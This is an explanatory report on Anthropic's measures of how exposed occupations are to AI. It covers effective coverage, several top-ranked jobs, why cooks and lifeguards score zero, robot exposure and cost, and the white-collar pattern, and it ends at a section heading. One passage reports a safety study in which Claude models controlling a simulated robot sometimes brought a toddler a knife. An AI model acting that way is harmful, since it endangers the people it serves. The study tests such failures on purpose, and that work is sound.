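Those figures come from an exercise in which Anthropic tried to estimate how much of a job Claude can do *successfully*. It called the result effective AI coverage:

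effective AI coverage = the sum, over all the occupation's tasks, of (share of working time × success rate)

A task that doesn't appear in the data adds nothing to a job's score. To estimate the share of time workers spend on each task, Anthropic combined its earlier estimates of how long the task takes with O*NET's survey of how often workers do it. It then compared the result with plain task coverage, the percentage of a job's tasks that appear in the app at all.

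Task coverage and effective coverage can differ. Suppose a job has ten tasks and people use Claude for five of them, so task coverage is 50%. If Claude succeeds at those five 70% of the time, effective coverage is 21% when they fill 30% of the working day and 56% when they fill 80%.

Data entry keyers had one of the highest effective coverages of any job. Medical transcriptionists and radiologists also moved up relative to plain task coverage, because their covered tasks, such as interpreting images and writing reports for radiologists, are the ones they spend most time on. Microbiologists moved down because people used Claude for half of the occupation's tasks, but not for the hands-on research with laboratory equipment that takes up much of a microbiologist's time. Most jobs with very high task coverage also moved down, because Claude sometimes fails and may not cover the longest tasks.

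Like the March ranking, the exercise weighted tasks by time, but it used only data from the app, required at least 15 observations instead of 100, and replaced the automated share with the success rate. The results still overlap. Anthropic picked out data entry keyers and database architects as jobs in which Claude was proficient at large parts of the work, and both have top-ten scores in March. Medical transcriptionists also have a top-ten score, but radiologists do not.

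Anthropic thinks that including a success rate arguably makes the measure more realistic. In one respect it clearly does, since someone still has to do the task if Claude's attempt fails. But the adjustment also introduces problems. Claude judges its own success, usually without seeing what happened after the conversation. People also tend to avoid requests they expect to fail, so the success rate for documents they chose to give Claude may be higher than it would be for all the documents a data entry keyer has to process, including crumpled forms.

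Usage is also hard to interpret for radiologists, because a conversation about a scan can come from a patient who wants to understand it, and a helpful answer does not reduce the radiologist's work. Anthropic makes a similar point about a conversation that resembles a teacher's lecture. It considers replacement likely for data entry clerks, because the document a user gives to Claude is usually one that somebody would otherwise have typed in. Of the five jobs, data entry is the one where usage seems to be the most direct evidence of replaced work, even without a controlled trial.

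### Medical records specialists

Medical records specialists organise and classify information about patients, but don't examine or treat them. In a hospital, they might find the diagnoses and procedures in a doctor's notes and assign the standard codes that insurers need to pay the bill. This work is called "coding", though it doesn't involve programming. They also keep records complete, protect them, and release them to people with a right to see them.

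The task in Anthropic's chart combines compiling, summarising and coding patient data. A language model suits this work because the doctor's notes are text and the result is a summary or a code from a fixed list. It can't easily take over responsibility for deciding who may see a record. Processing admission papers may also require access to the hospital's systems, which a person using the Claude app wouldn't have.

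The most detailed evidence on this job predates the ranking. *Evaluating User Interactions and Adoption Patterns of Generative AI in Health Care* (Alain, 2025) examined more than four million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Thirteen of the occupation's 20 tasks appeared in those conversations, the highest share among the 25 health care occupations for which people used Claude most. By comparison, six of pharmacists' 20 tasks appeared.

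Those 13 tasks made up about 0.1% of all conversations, while computing made up 37%. A job with so little use can rank fourth because the threshold is low. 0.1% of four million conversations is about 4,000, or roughly 300 for each of the 13 tasks, and the March ranking requires 100. Alain's data include personal use and exclude the API, so the numbers won't exactly match those in the March ranking, but they show how a small amount of use spread over many tasks can produce a high score.

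Alain stresses that the data can't show which of these users were health workers and which were patients. A patient asking for a summary of her own records could look much like a records specialist at work. The March ranking counts only work-related use, which should remove many such conversations. But it relies on Claude to recognise which conversations are work-related, and some of those that remain might still come from nurses or medical students.

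Errors in matching conversations to tasks also matter more for a job like this. Alain reports that Anthropic's researchers checked 150 examples by hand and judged that 86% were matched to the right O*NET task. At that error rate, more than half a million conversations in a sample of four million would be under the wrong task. Most errors probably put a conversation under a closely related task, and for common tasks they may largely cancel out. But a few misclassified conversations could push a rare task over the threshold. Anthropic may have improved the matching since then.

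Massenkoff and McCrory don't say whether the use comes mainly from chat or the API. Anthropic's marketing suggests that some of it comes through the API. In *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, Anthropic invites health companies to use its developer platform to build tools for reviewing patients' charts. An Anthropic customer story describes clinical data abstraction, in which trained staff search a patient's records for specific facts, such as whether an infection followed surgery within 30 days. Doing this by hand takes an hour per case on average and up to five or six hours for complex cases.

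Such pages describe a plausible use that Anthropic wants to sell, but they don't show how many hospitals have adopted it. Paubox, which sells email services to health care organisations, reports that Claude can now look up ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses, to help check bills. Anthropic announced this feature in January 2026, after the period covered by the ranking's usage data, so it can't explain the score. If hospitals adopt it, it should add to the automated share in later editions.

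### Market research analysts and marketing specialists

A market research analyst gathers and analyses data on customers, competitors and prices, and reports the results to people who decide what to sell and how. The US classification puts marketing specialists under the same code, so the occupation also includes people who plan campaigns and write material for them. The single score of 64.8% covers both kinds of work.

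Anthropic's chart shows the last step, in which the analyst illustrates the findings with graphs and turns complicated results into plain text. This is close to what people generally ask Claude to do at work. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic found that across all occupations, documents and reports were the most common output of work-related conversations in the app, at 20%, and analyses and summaries made up another 6%. Of the conversations that produced marketing content, 80% were for work, so most would remain after the ranking filters out personal use.

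Claude can also help with earlier steps in the job. An analyst can upload a spreadsheet of sales figures, have Claude write the code to analyse it, and ask for a chart. She can also have it draft a questionnaire or summarise a competitor's annual report, but it can't give her data that nobody has collected. Much of the uncovered time probably goes to interviewing customers, running discussion groups and persuading sceptical clients to act on the results.

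Some of this work happens in chat, often with much back and forth. Anthropic found that the median app session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session for the same output had a single human prompt. The app sessions would often count as augmentative, which lowers a task's coverage, so the score of 64.8% suggests either that the covered tasks fill well over 65% of working time or that API use raises their automated share. The published averages fit both explanations.

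Good quality is less safe to assume in market analysis than in data entry. Developing an analysis plan is one of the college-level tasks for which Anthropic reports a 66% success rate in the app, slightly below the rate for simple product questions. An error in an analysis is also harder to spot than a wrong digit in a form, because the report may read well and still draw the wrong conclusion.

A 2025 controlled trial comes closer than the programming trials to testing whether AI can replace a person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,310 participants to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. Productivity per person was 60% higher in the teams with an AI agent than in the all-human teams. Since the AI teams had one person instead of two, this implies that a person with an AI produced roughly four-fifths as much as two people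 together.

The AI-assisted teams wrote better text, while the all-human teams made better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where people saw them about five million times, and the two groups' work performed similarly overall. An employer could respond by using one person where it now uses two, or it could equally commission more advertisements. The participants in the experiment had no clients, budgets or colleagues to deal with, so the trial is better evidence about producing marketing material than about the whole job.

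In an older trial by Noy and Zhang (2023), 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, did writing tasks suited to their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. However, the trial used a much weaker model than today's, and the tasks took less than an hour.

### What the five jobs have in common

The five jobs differ in pay and skill, but in each of them both the material people work from and the product they make can be stored on a computer. The work includes revising code, replying to complaints, entering scanned bills into a database, and summarizing doctors' notes and assigning codes to them. A person can often give Claude everything such a task requires and receive the finished product in the same place.

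Digital work alone doesn't guarantee a high score, as software developers and the average for office jobs show. Technical writers also show this. In the January report, Anthropic found that people used Claude to review published material and recommend revisions, but not to draw sketches or observe production, which are also part of the job. Time spent on those last two tasks lowers the score, even though the final product is a document.

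In all five occupations, covered tasks also fill most of the workday. A data entry keyer has one dominant task, so a single popular use of Claude is nearly enough to cover most of the day. A programmer has more tasks, but many are variations on writing and correcting code, so people who use Claude for one usually use it for the others. Both patterns raise the average without requiring Claude to be good at a wide range of work.

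The consequences for workers may differ, because people can move their effort to other tasks only if their job has enough of them. A market research analyst still has studies to design and clients to meet. If software takes over a data entry keyer's main task, she has about a quarter of her day left, and part of that is spent checking and filing the data she used to enter.

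## Why cooks, lifeguards and other hands-on jobs score zero

An occupation scores zero when none of its tasks has any coverage. A task can have no coverage because it is physical work that a language model can't speed up, which gives it a theoretical capability score, β, of 0. It can also be feasible for a language model but appear fewer than 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic. Or people may do it with another product whose use Anthropic can't see, such as ChatGPT or a stock-control program with AI built in. Of these reasons, only a β of 0 reflects a limit on what AI can do, and it covers only language models.

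The published score is the same in every case. In a random fifth of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to the Claude data, 3,134 tasks score zero. Of these, 49% have a β of 0, and the other 51% are tasks that a language model could supposedly speed up but for which people rarely or never use Claude. This suggests that roughly half of all zeros aren't evidence that AI can't do the task. The Claude data doesn't show how many of those tasks people do with a rival product and how many they do without AI.

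In hands-on jobs, β explains more of the zeros. Mouchel and colleagues used a classification of O*NET tasks as physical or non-physical from a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that 79% of the physical tasks have a β of 0. In 2023, GPT-4 rated the other fifth as feasible for a language model, at least with added software. Some of those ratings look like mistakes. General pediatricians have an average β of 0.48 based on GPT-4's ratings, but score 0.05 on a newer index from Mouchel and colleagues, which treats work dominated by physical execution or personal contact as unexposed. Protective service, which includes lifeguards, is among the three occupational groups where the newer index falls furthest below β.

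If such ratings were corrected, tasks that people don't use Claude for would still score zero, but the reason would change from "feasible but unused" to "not feasible".

A zero also doesn't mean that language models could do none of an occupation's tasks. Food service and protective service are not on Euronews's (2026) list of occupational groups in which language models could theoretically do more than half of the work, but the models might still be able to do a substantial share of the work in those two groups.

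### Cooks and lifeguards, task by task

O*NET has separate entries for restaurant, fast-food, short-order and institutional cooks, and it groups lifeguards and ski patrollers in one occupation. The table paraphrases some of the tasks O*NET lists for restaurant cooks and lifeguards. The reasons in the last column are inferences from the scoring rules, not published ratings.

| Occupation | Task | Likely reason for zero coverage |
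|---|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | Season and cook food | β of 0 |
| Restaurant cooks | Wash, peel and cut vegetables | β of 0 |
| Restaurant cooks | Clean and inspect food preparation areas | β of 0 |
| Restaurant cooks | Estimate how much food is needed, then order it or fetch it from storage | β of 0 or too few observations |
| Restaurant cooks | Plan and price menu items | Too few observations |
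| Lifeguards | Watch swimming areas from a tower or on patrol | β of 0 |
| Lifeguards | Rescue people in distress | β of 0 |
| Lifeguards | Give first aid or resuscitation | β of 0 |
| Lifeguards | Teach swimming and explain safety precautions | β of 0 or too few observations |
| Lifeguards | Record weather, beach conditions and injuries | Too few observations |

Cooks spend most of their shifts preparing food and cleaning up. Claude can explain how to tell whether a chicken is done, but that doesn't make it roast faster, and someone still has to put it in the oven, take it out and check it.

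A lifeguard's work consists mostly of being present and watching swimmers, so there is little to speed up, and stopping to type a question would interrupt the watching. Some pools use AI programs linked to cameras to help spot swimmers in trouble. These programs aren't language models, and their use doesn't appear in Claude's traffic, so lifeguards would still score zero even if every pool had such a system.

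Cooks also write menus, supply orders and accounts, and lifeguards write incident reports and daily logs. Language models are good at this kind of writing, but it takes up little of the working day. Suppose a cook spends 4% of her time on it. Her occupation's observed exposure would be 4% if people handed all of that work to Claude, and 2% if they only used Claude to help with it.

Written tasks take up a small share of the time in these jobs, which explains a low score. The score is exactly zero only if none of those tasks counts toward it.

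Menu planning probably doesn't raise cooks' score because several occupations share the task. O*NET lists chefs and head cooks as a separate occupation, and they also price menus, as do some food service managers. A conversation about what to charge for a lamb dish could match any of these occupations, so Anthropic may split the observations between them. Many people also ask Claude what to make for dinner, but the ranking leaves out personal use.

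O*NET combines estimating demand, ordering supplies and fetching food from storage into one task. A restaurant owner who asks Claude to forecast next week's fish order is doing only part of that task, and the request may more closely resemble a purchasing manager's task. A lifeguard's log, by contrast, is specific to the job, so almost nobody else makes similar requests. The log is also short, and ticking boxes for wind and water temperature takes less time than explaining them to a chatbot.

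Some tasks that are mostly physical or depend on personal contact also include writing. Mouchel and colleagues found that their newer index rated 24% of tasks with measurable Claude use (304 of 1,288) as unexposed. Most of these involve some drafting or record-keeping, but most of the time goes to other work. Observed exposure treats such a task as at least half covered for all the time it takes, including hours spent away from a computer. The scoring rule can therefore overstate the exposure of hands-on work as well as understate it. If enough people used Claude for a task's paperwork, the whole task could count, though this hasn't happened with any of the tasks cooks and lifeguards do.

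### Why a fixed count works against small and screenless jobs

The fixed threshold favours large occupations. Suppose one worker in 500 asks Claude about a task during the sampled weeks. In an occupation of 500,000 people, that produces 1,000 observations, enough for the task to count. In an occupation of 20,000, it produces only 40, so the task scores zero even though workers use Claude at the same rate. Motorcycle mechanics, one of the six zero-scoring jobs that Massenkoff and McCrory name, number fewer than 20,000 in the US. Users in other countries may add to the count, but jobs that are rare in the US are usually rare in those countries too.

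The size of an occupation can't fully explain the zero scores. The US has more than two million cooks. Lifeguards, ski patrollers and similar workers number somewhat over 100,000, close to the number of computer programmers, who rank first.

A cook with wet hands and several orders due within minutes can't use Claude as easily as a programmer, who already works on a screen and can keep it open in another window. The restaurant also has little reason to connect its kitchen to Claude through the API, because it can send Claude only what is already in digital form, and cooks work mostly with physical food. Few requests from a cook's work are therefore likely to reach Claude, either directly or through the API.

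Requests from people outside an occupation widen the gap. Many people who aren't programmers ask Claude to write code, which raises the count for programming tasks, but hardly anyone outside a kitchen has a work-related reason to ask about cleaning a grill. Few of Claude's users are food workers, which further lowers the count for kitchen tasks.

These jobs fall short of a low threshold for use, as the fourth place of medical records specialists shows. A modest rise in use could give some zero-scoring occupations a positive score, particularly those that involve more paperwork than cooking does. They wouldn't move far up the ranking, because their scores can't exceed the share of working time spent on the newly covered tasks.

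Claude can also affect a job without anyone in that job using it. If a restaurant manager has Claude plan the week's rota and menu, the cook's work changes, but Anthropic records only the manager's session. In its June 2026 index report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not been able to see Claude's impact outside users' sessions, and it began a survey to fill part of the gap. Respondents reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggests. But they were all Claude users, so the survey is weak evidence about kitchens and beaches where nobody uses Claude.

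### How much physical work robots can do

Robots, as well as language models, could take over hands-on work. Anthropic's robot index, *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026), defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. This includes more than humanoids but excludes machines that a person controls. Automated car washes and warehouse arms count, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), but surgical systems that a doctor operates remotely do not.

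The method resembles the one behind β. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an analysis of about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, weighted by working time and employment. The researchers also classified tasks by the settings in which robots can do them. Robots can do some tasks only in places designed for robots, such as an assembly line, others in reasonably orderly workplaces such as warehouses, and a few in unpredictable places such as public roads.

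By this measure, physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours, and today's robots can perform 74% of that work, or 34% of all hours, though mostly in limited settings. The 34% figure measures capability, so it should be compared with β rather than observed exposure. A robot equivalent of observed exposure would count only the work robots are actually doing, and would surely be much lower.

Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time goes to tasks exposed to either robots or language models. Tasks exposed to robots take up 34% of working time, so tasks exposed only to language models must take up about 46%. The remaining 20% is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that current robots lack. If language models can do none of the physical tasks that robots can't, about 12% of working time would be unexposed physical work and 8% would be other unexposed work. That assumption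 is a little too strict, because GPT-4 rated a fifth of physical tasks as feasible for a language model.

Hands-on jobs fall at both ends of the robot index. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, and robots can do 97% of the work in packing jobs, according to 최. Nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even in tightly controlled surroundings. Motorcycle mechanics are therefore likely to have low exposure to both robots and language models.

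The examples in the study's key findings don't include cooks, dishwashers or lifeguards, but its definitions suggest where they might fall. A dishwashing machine does much the same thing as a car wash, and frying the same potatoes all day is more like packing boxes than repairing a boiler. Much of the physical work in a fast-food kitchen could plausibly count as feasible for a robot if the kitchen were built around it. The work would be harder for a robot in a restaurant that changes its menu every week. Lifeguards probably rank lower still, because pulling a panicking swimmer out of the surf is very different from assembly-line work.

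*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) lists 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, and uses a language model to score how closely each one relates to the 52 human abilities that O*NET records for occupations. The resulting index covers 774 occupations and is higher for jobs that pay less and require less education. Anthropic found the same pattern among workers exposed to robots.

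The two studies agree on who is exposed, but an index of abilities can't show that a robot could do a particular job. Cutting vegetables and packing boxes both require gripping things, which raises both scores even if no robot can cut vegetables in a busy kitchen. The paper describes its scores as an upper bound because they ignore cost, adoption and whether the technology is ready.

### Why few employers would buy the robots yet

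Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, Anthropic finds. They can already compete in some jobs, such as packing. Welding shows why they can't yet compete in most others. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person, Choi reports. Cooking has the same difficulty. A machine that fries well still needs a person or another machine to load it, clean it and check for spoiled fish.

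Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, prices would take about seven years to fall by 20%, which would make robots cost-competitive for only 0.8% of working hours. Reaching 10% of hours would take 40 years, by which time robots would cost roughly 70% less than today.

These projections extrapolate from past prices, mostly of specialised robots, so a cheap general-purpose robot would make them wrong. InternetUA reports that companies are spending billions on robots with human physical abilities, and that surveys of businesses suggest robot use in the US could nearly double within three years. Because robot use is low now, doubling it would still leave most kitchens without one. Anthropic also names regulation and customers' preferences as barriers, and diners may well care more about who cooks their food than who packed it.

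Robots' abilities have also improved slowly. According to Anthropic, the amount of physical work that robots can't do has shrunk by roughly 2% a year. They still can't do 26% of physical work, so that rate amounts to about half a percentage point of all physical work a year.

Predictions of faster progress have a poor record. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. But they think the evidence now suggests that robots are coming. General-purpose models not built for robotics have begun to control robots, and one of them, Astra, beat specialised robot models at handling objects.

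The researchers' own experiments show that AI models still have far to go in controlling robots. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is not a good estimate of how often a household robot would do this. But the results do show that a model can recognize in a written scenario that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to apply that knowledge when controlling a robot.

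Cooks could lose most of their work to robots running on Claude and still have an observed exposure of zero until someone updated the 2023 ratings. Even if a restaurant chain's robots sent Claude millions of requests a day while frying and plating food, easily passing the threshold of 100, those tasks would get zero coverage because their β is 0.

### Why a zero is not a sign of job security

Jobs that score zero can still be vulnerable. Massenkoff and McCrory show that when the pandemic struck in 2020, unemployment rose much more among workers in the zero-exposure group than among those in the top quartile. People have to do these jobs in person, which keeps the jobs out of Claude's traffic but made them vulnerable in the pandemic. AI could also affect these jobs in two indirect ways that observed exposure doesn't include. A cafe that serves office workers loses customers if the offices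 shrink, and people who leave office jobs may compete for hands-on work and hold down its pay.

According to Anthropic's robot study, wages and employment have fallen more over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. Robots may not have caused all of this, since many of these jobs also faced foreign competition. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions about employment. Still, the declines show that jobs have not been protected simply because they involve physical work.

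The zero is dated even as a description of language models, because Anthropic (2026) collected the more recent of its two usage samples in November 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and several generations of models have followed. A cook's or lifeguard's zero means that in late 2025 people rarely used Claude for the parts of the job that a language model was thought able to speed up, and it is not a forecast that the job is safe.

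## Why white-collar and highly educated work scores high

Massenkoff and McCrory used a 2022 US government survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose jobs score zero. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. They were also older, 16 percentage points more likely to be female, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian.

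### What the 2022 survey can show

The figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of roughly 60,000 households that the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. Interviewers ask people about their jobs, education and background, but not about Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory gave each respondent the score for their occupation, using a published table to match the survey's job codes to O*NET's. The 16-point gap therefore means that women more often hold jobs whose tasks people bring to Claude, not that women use Claude more than men do.

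The interviews took place from August to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Those months were probably chosen because a later survey could have picked up AI's effects on who holds exposed jobs. For example, if employers had responded to AI by hiring fewer young people into those jobs, the exposed group would look older and better paid partly because of AI. The drawback is that the comparison combines the workforce of 2022 with Claude use from 2025, but this probably matters little because the mix of people in most occupations changes slowly.

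The comparison leaves out the 45% of workers whose jobs fall between the two groups, so the gaps are probably wider than they would be between the most exposed workers and everyone else. "Highly educated" is also relative, because more than four in five of the most exposed workers have no graduate degree.

The exposed group probably has more women because it includes many office and administrative workers, most of whom are women. Programmers are mostly men, but customer service representatives outnumber them by more than twenty to one. The zero-exposure group includes mechanics and other trades that employ few women.

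*Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) describes the exposed worker as "the lawyer, the financial analyst, the software developer, not the warehouse worker". Of the three occupations it calls exposed, only financial analysts are in the top ten. Lawyers and developers are probably in the top quartile, since it covers a quarter of the workforce and the average occupation scores only 8%. The top quartile also includes customer service representatives, who outnumber lawyers and don't need a degree. A group can have high average pay and education and still include many clerical workers.

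### Work made of text, code and numbers

The simplest explanation for the white-collar pattern is that office jobs consist largely of work with text, code and numbers, which language models can handle. As a first test, the table shows average scores for eight of the 22 broad occupational groups. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated these averages by giving more weight to occupations that employ more people. The 33% for computing comes from their text, and the other figures come from Yanatma.

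| Occupational group | Theoretical capability | Observed exposure | Observed as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 90% | 34% | 38% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 33% | 35% |
| Business and finance | 94% | 28% | 30% |
| Sales | 62% | 27% | 43% |
| Legal | 89% | 20% | 23% |
| Arts and media | 84% | 19% | 23% |
| Education and library | 62% | 18% | 30% |
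| Architecture and engineering | 85% | about 4% | 5% |

Yanatma puts observed exposure in computing at 35.8%, which would rank that group above office work. The reason the two figures differ is unclear, so the order of the top two groups is uncertain.

Groups that involve mostly manual work can't have high observed exposure because language models can't do most of that work. Theoretical capability is 12% in transportation, 17% in construction and 19% in production. Whether people work with information or physical materials therefore explains much of the gap between office work and construction.

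Theoretical capability explains much less of the variation among white-collar groups. Legal work and office administration have almost the same theoretical capability, but observed exposure is 20% in legal work and 34% in office administration. Sales has much lower theoretical capability than legal work but higher observed exposure. Architecture and engineering is the extreme case, with a theoretical capability of 85% and almost no observed exposure.

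White-collar work may score high partly because of how the theoretical figures count tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory describe the figures as averages of β, which gives half credit to tasks that need added software, but they look too high for that. Mouchel and colleagues put average β at 0.49 for legal occupations and 0.52 for business and finance, compared with 89% and 94% in Anthropic's chart. The two analyses weight tasks and occupations differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points. The chart probably gives full credit to every task with a β of at least 0.5.

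If so, a rough calculation shows how legal work divides. Let *a* be the share of working time in tasks with a β of 1, and *b* the share in tasks with a β of 0.5:

a + b = 0.89

a + 0.5b = 0.49

The solution is *b* = 0.80 and *a* = 0.09. On these figures, a language model alone could speed up only about 9% of legal work, and another 80% could be sped up with added software. The exact split is unreliable because the two averages use different weights, but the share that needs added software is clearly large.

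This helps explain the low observed exposure of legal work, because people mostly bring Claude tasks with a β of 1. Claude may still be able to do tasks with a lower β. For example, reviewing a long contract would have needed added software in 2023 because of the raters' 2,000-word limit, but not in 2025.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, by Siyi Yu, offers another kind of check on whether physical work matters more than education. Yu compared average β with an index of bad working conditions, such as hazards, dirt and monotony. Among occupations in the same broad group, a β one standard deviation higher goes with conditions that are 0.34 standard deviations better. That difference shrank to 0.09 after Yu accounted for physical demands such as climbing and kneeling, and it barely changed when Yu added education, training and pay.

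Exposed jobs are more comfortable mainly because they involve less physical work, not because the people who do them have more schooling. Yu's analysis covers working conditions and the theoretical rating, so it doesn't directly explain observed exposure. But it suggests that education can look important simply because educated people do less physical work.

### Work that people can do from home

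Jobs that people can do remotely tend to be more exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), whose work Steele and Cruz summarise in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, studied job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries and found a correlation of 0.7 between whether people can do a job remotely and whether generative AI can do it. Each measure therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

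The link between remote work and exposure is hard to separate from the first explanation. People can work from home when their materials can be kept on a computer, and a language model can help them for the same reason. Remote work is therefore a good sign of exposure but may not cause it.

The ability to work remotely also doesn't explain the differences among white-collar groups. Lawyers can draft contracts and engineers can run calculations at home, yet both groups score lower than sales, which includes many people who work in shops.

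### Work that people can hand over in pieces

Remote work might still affect exposure indirectly, by changing how firms organise jobs. In an office, an employee can learn how to handle an unusual invoice by asking the person at the next desk. When that person works from home, somebody has to write the procedure down. The firm can then give the written procedure to an AI too.

Schubert (2025) found some evidence for this in US job postings, according to Steele and Cruz. A 10-percentage-point larger shift to remote work during the pandemic was associated with a 0.4-point rise in the share of a firm's later postings that mentioned AI. That is noticeable, given that only 5.7% of US postings on the job site Indeed used AI-related language in May 2026. But a posting that mentions AI may just mean that the firm wants someone who can use it, and doesn't show that the firm has handed any tasks over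 to AI. The link might also exist only because firms that are quick to adopt new technology took up both remote work and AI.

Still, this explanation fits the group figures better than the first two. A customer's complaint arrives with most of the information needed to answer it, and the reply is useful by itself. The same is true of a price quote or a follow-up email in sales. But a structural engineer's calculation depends on the site, the architect's drawings and decisions other people have already made. She would have to explain these to Claude before it could help, then check that the result fits the rest of the building.

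Nobody in this debate has scored occupations by how easily their tasks can be separated from the rest of the job, which weakens this explanation. Without such a score, people can see a job's high exposure score and then conclude that its tasks must be easy to hand over. A fair test would rate the tasks before comparing those ratings with Claude use.

### How much education explains

In its January 2026 index report, Anthropic found that the tasks people bring to Claude need more education than the average task in the economy. Tasks that appeared in the Claude app needed an average of 14.4 years of schooling, about the level of a two-year college degree, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks.

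O*NET doesn't record how much education each task needs, so Anthropic estimated it by training a statistical model to predict an occupation's typical education from the wording of its tasks, then applying the model to individual tasks. A task's estimate can therefore be much higher than the typical schooling for its job. Legal secretaries, for example, typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model assigns 17.7 years to searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case, because the task resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

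A task gets a high education estimate if it sounds like something a highly educated worker does, so the 1.2-year gap largely reflects the fact that people use Claude for white-collar tasks. It doesn't show that people use Claude because those tasks require education. The comparison also covers only the app, while businesses send a good deal of routine office work through the API.

Education could still have its own effect if people gain more from AI help on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude makes work about 9 times faster when the request takes a high school education to understand, and 12 times faster when it takes a college degree. Claude succeeds slightly less often on the harder tasks, but the expected gain is still larger. The exact multiples are unreliable, though, because Claude estimated how long the work would take with and without AI.

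Anthropic found that the automated share was about the same at every level of education, so greater automation doesn't explain why more educated work scores higher. Education might make a task more likely to count towards the score, but it doesn't seem to raise the coverage of tasks that do count.

Five of the ten most exposed occupations don't typically require a bachelor's degree, which is the clearest evidence against education as the main explanation. Customer service representatives, ranked second, and data entry keyers, ranked third, usually need only a high school diploma. The other three are medical records specialists, wholesale sales representatives and computer user support specialists.

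The same pattern appears outside Claude's traffic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked occupations by theoretical capability, and two data specialties came first and second, followed by typists, telemarketers and payroll clerks. Data analysis, typing and payroll work all score high because nearly all of the work is on a screen.

Exposed workers are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree as workers in the zero-exposure group. Much of that ratio is probably due to how few graduates work in zero-exposure jobs. Most jobs that need a graduate degree include some common writing or analysis that people bring to Claude, so few of them score zero. The ratio doesn't show that the most exposed jobs need graduate degrees, which is why clerical jobs can also rank high.

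### Doctors, lawyers, teachers and engineers

Exposure does not simply rise with education. Doctors are the clearest counterexample, because they have some of the longest training but are not at the top. Anthropic's first study of Claude conversations, in early 2025, found that use peaked among occupations in the upper quarter of the pay scale and dropped at both extremes, with relatively low use for both physicians and restaurant workers. Most of the high-use occupations in the upper quarter were software jobs, which partly reflects who uses Claude.

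That study measured the amount of use, not observed exposure. But language models can also do less of the work in medicine than in most professions. Yanatma puts theoretical capability at 60% for healthcare practitioners, a group that includes nurses and pharmacists, compared with about 90% for law and management. A doctor needs to examine patients, and someone has to take responsibility for the treatment. Steele and Cruz averaged five measures of exposure and found doctors and chief executives near the middle, even though they are among the best-paid workers. On the same average, exposure peaked among jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, not an advanced one.

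Management fits this pattern too. Its theoretical capability is 91%, but Yanatma doesn't list it among the groups with relatively high observed exposure, so its observed exposure is probably below education's 18%. Managers' pay and schooling evidently don't guarantee a high score.

The 20% average for lawyers covers everyone in the legal group, including paralegals. Massenkoff and McCrory give representing clients in court as an example of work that AI still cannot do. AI is better suited to drafting and research, but Mouchel and colleagues point out that legal professionals often rely on specialised services, so Claude's traffic may understate how much they use AI. The legal score is therefore more likely to be too low than the score for programmers, for example.

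Heavy AI use doesn't necessarily lead to high exposure, and teaching is an example. Education and library tasks made up 15% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025, second only to computing, according to Anthropic. But these conversations were mostly for help with coursework and teaching materials, and many probably came from students, whose homework shouldn't raise a teacher's score.

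The way teachers use Claude also limits their scores. Anthropic found that they use it to grade, advise students, write grant applications and do research, but Claude can't deliver a lecture in person. Steele and Cruz found that the tasks where augmentative use most exceeds automated use are mainly teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, so these tasks get lower coverage. The education group's 18% fits jobs with some tasks that people very often use Claude for and many hours in front of a class.

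The low observed exposure of engineers and architects, about 4%, is harder to explain. DataDrivenAEC's *AI Adoption in AEC*, a newsletter article for the building industry, reports Anthropic's early finding that architecture and engineering accounted for 4.5% of Claude conversations but only 1.7% of the US workforce.

Most of the conversations may concern a few tasks that take up little of an engineer's day, or many may have come from engineering students, whose coursework the ranking would leave out. O*NET also divides engineering into many specialties with their own task lists, so the use may be spread across tasks that each have fewer than 100 observations. These explanations could all be partly true, and the group figures can't separate them.

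The tools engineers use probably matter as well. Much of their work happens in design software and produces a drawing or model of a structure. Language models might speed this up if they were built into that software, and the 2023 rules would count that as feasible. But a person using the Claude app would have to describe the structure in words or upload images of it, then transfer the answer to the drawing. Some designs also need approval from a licensed engineer.

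### How this differs from earlier computerisation

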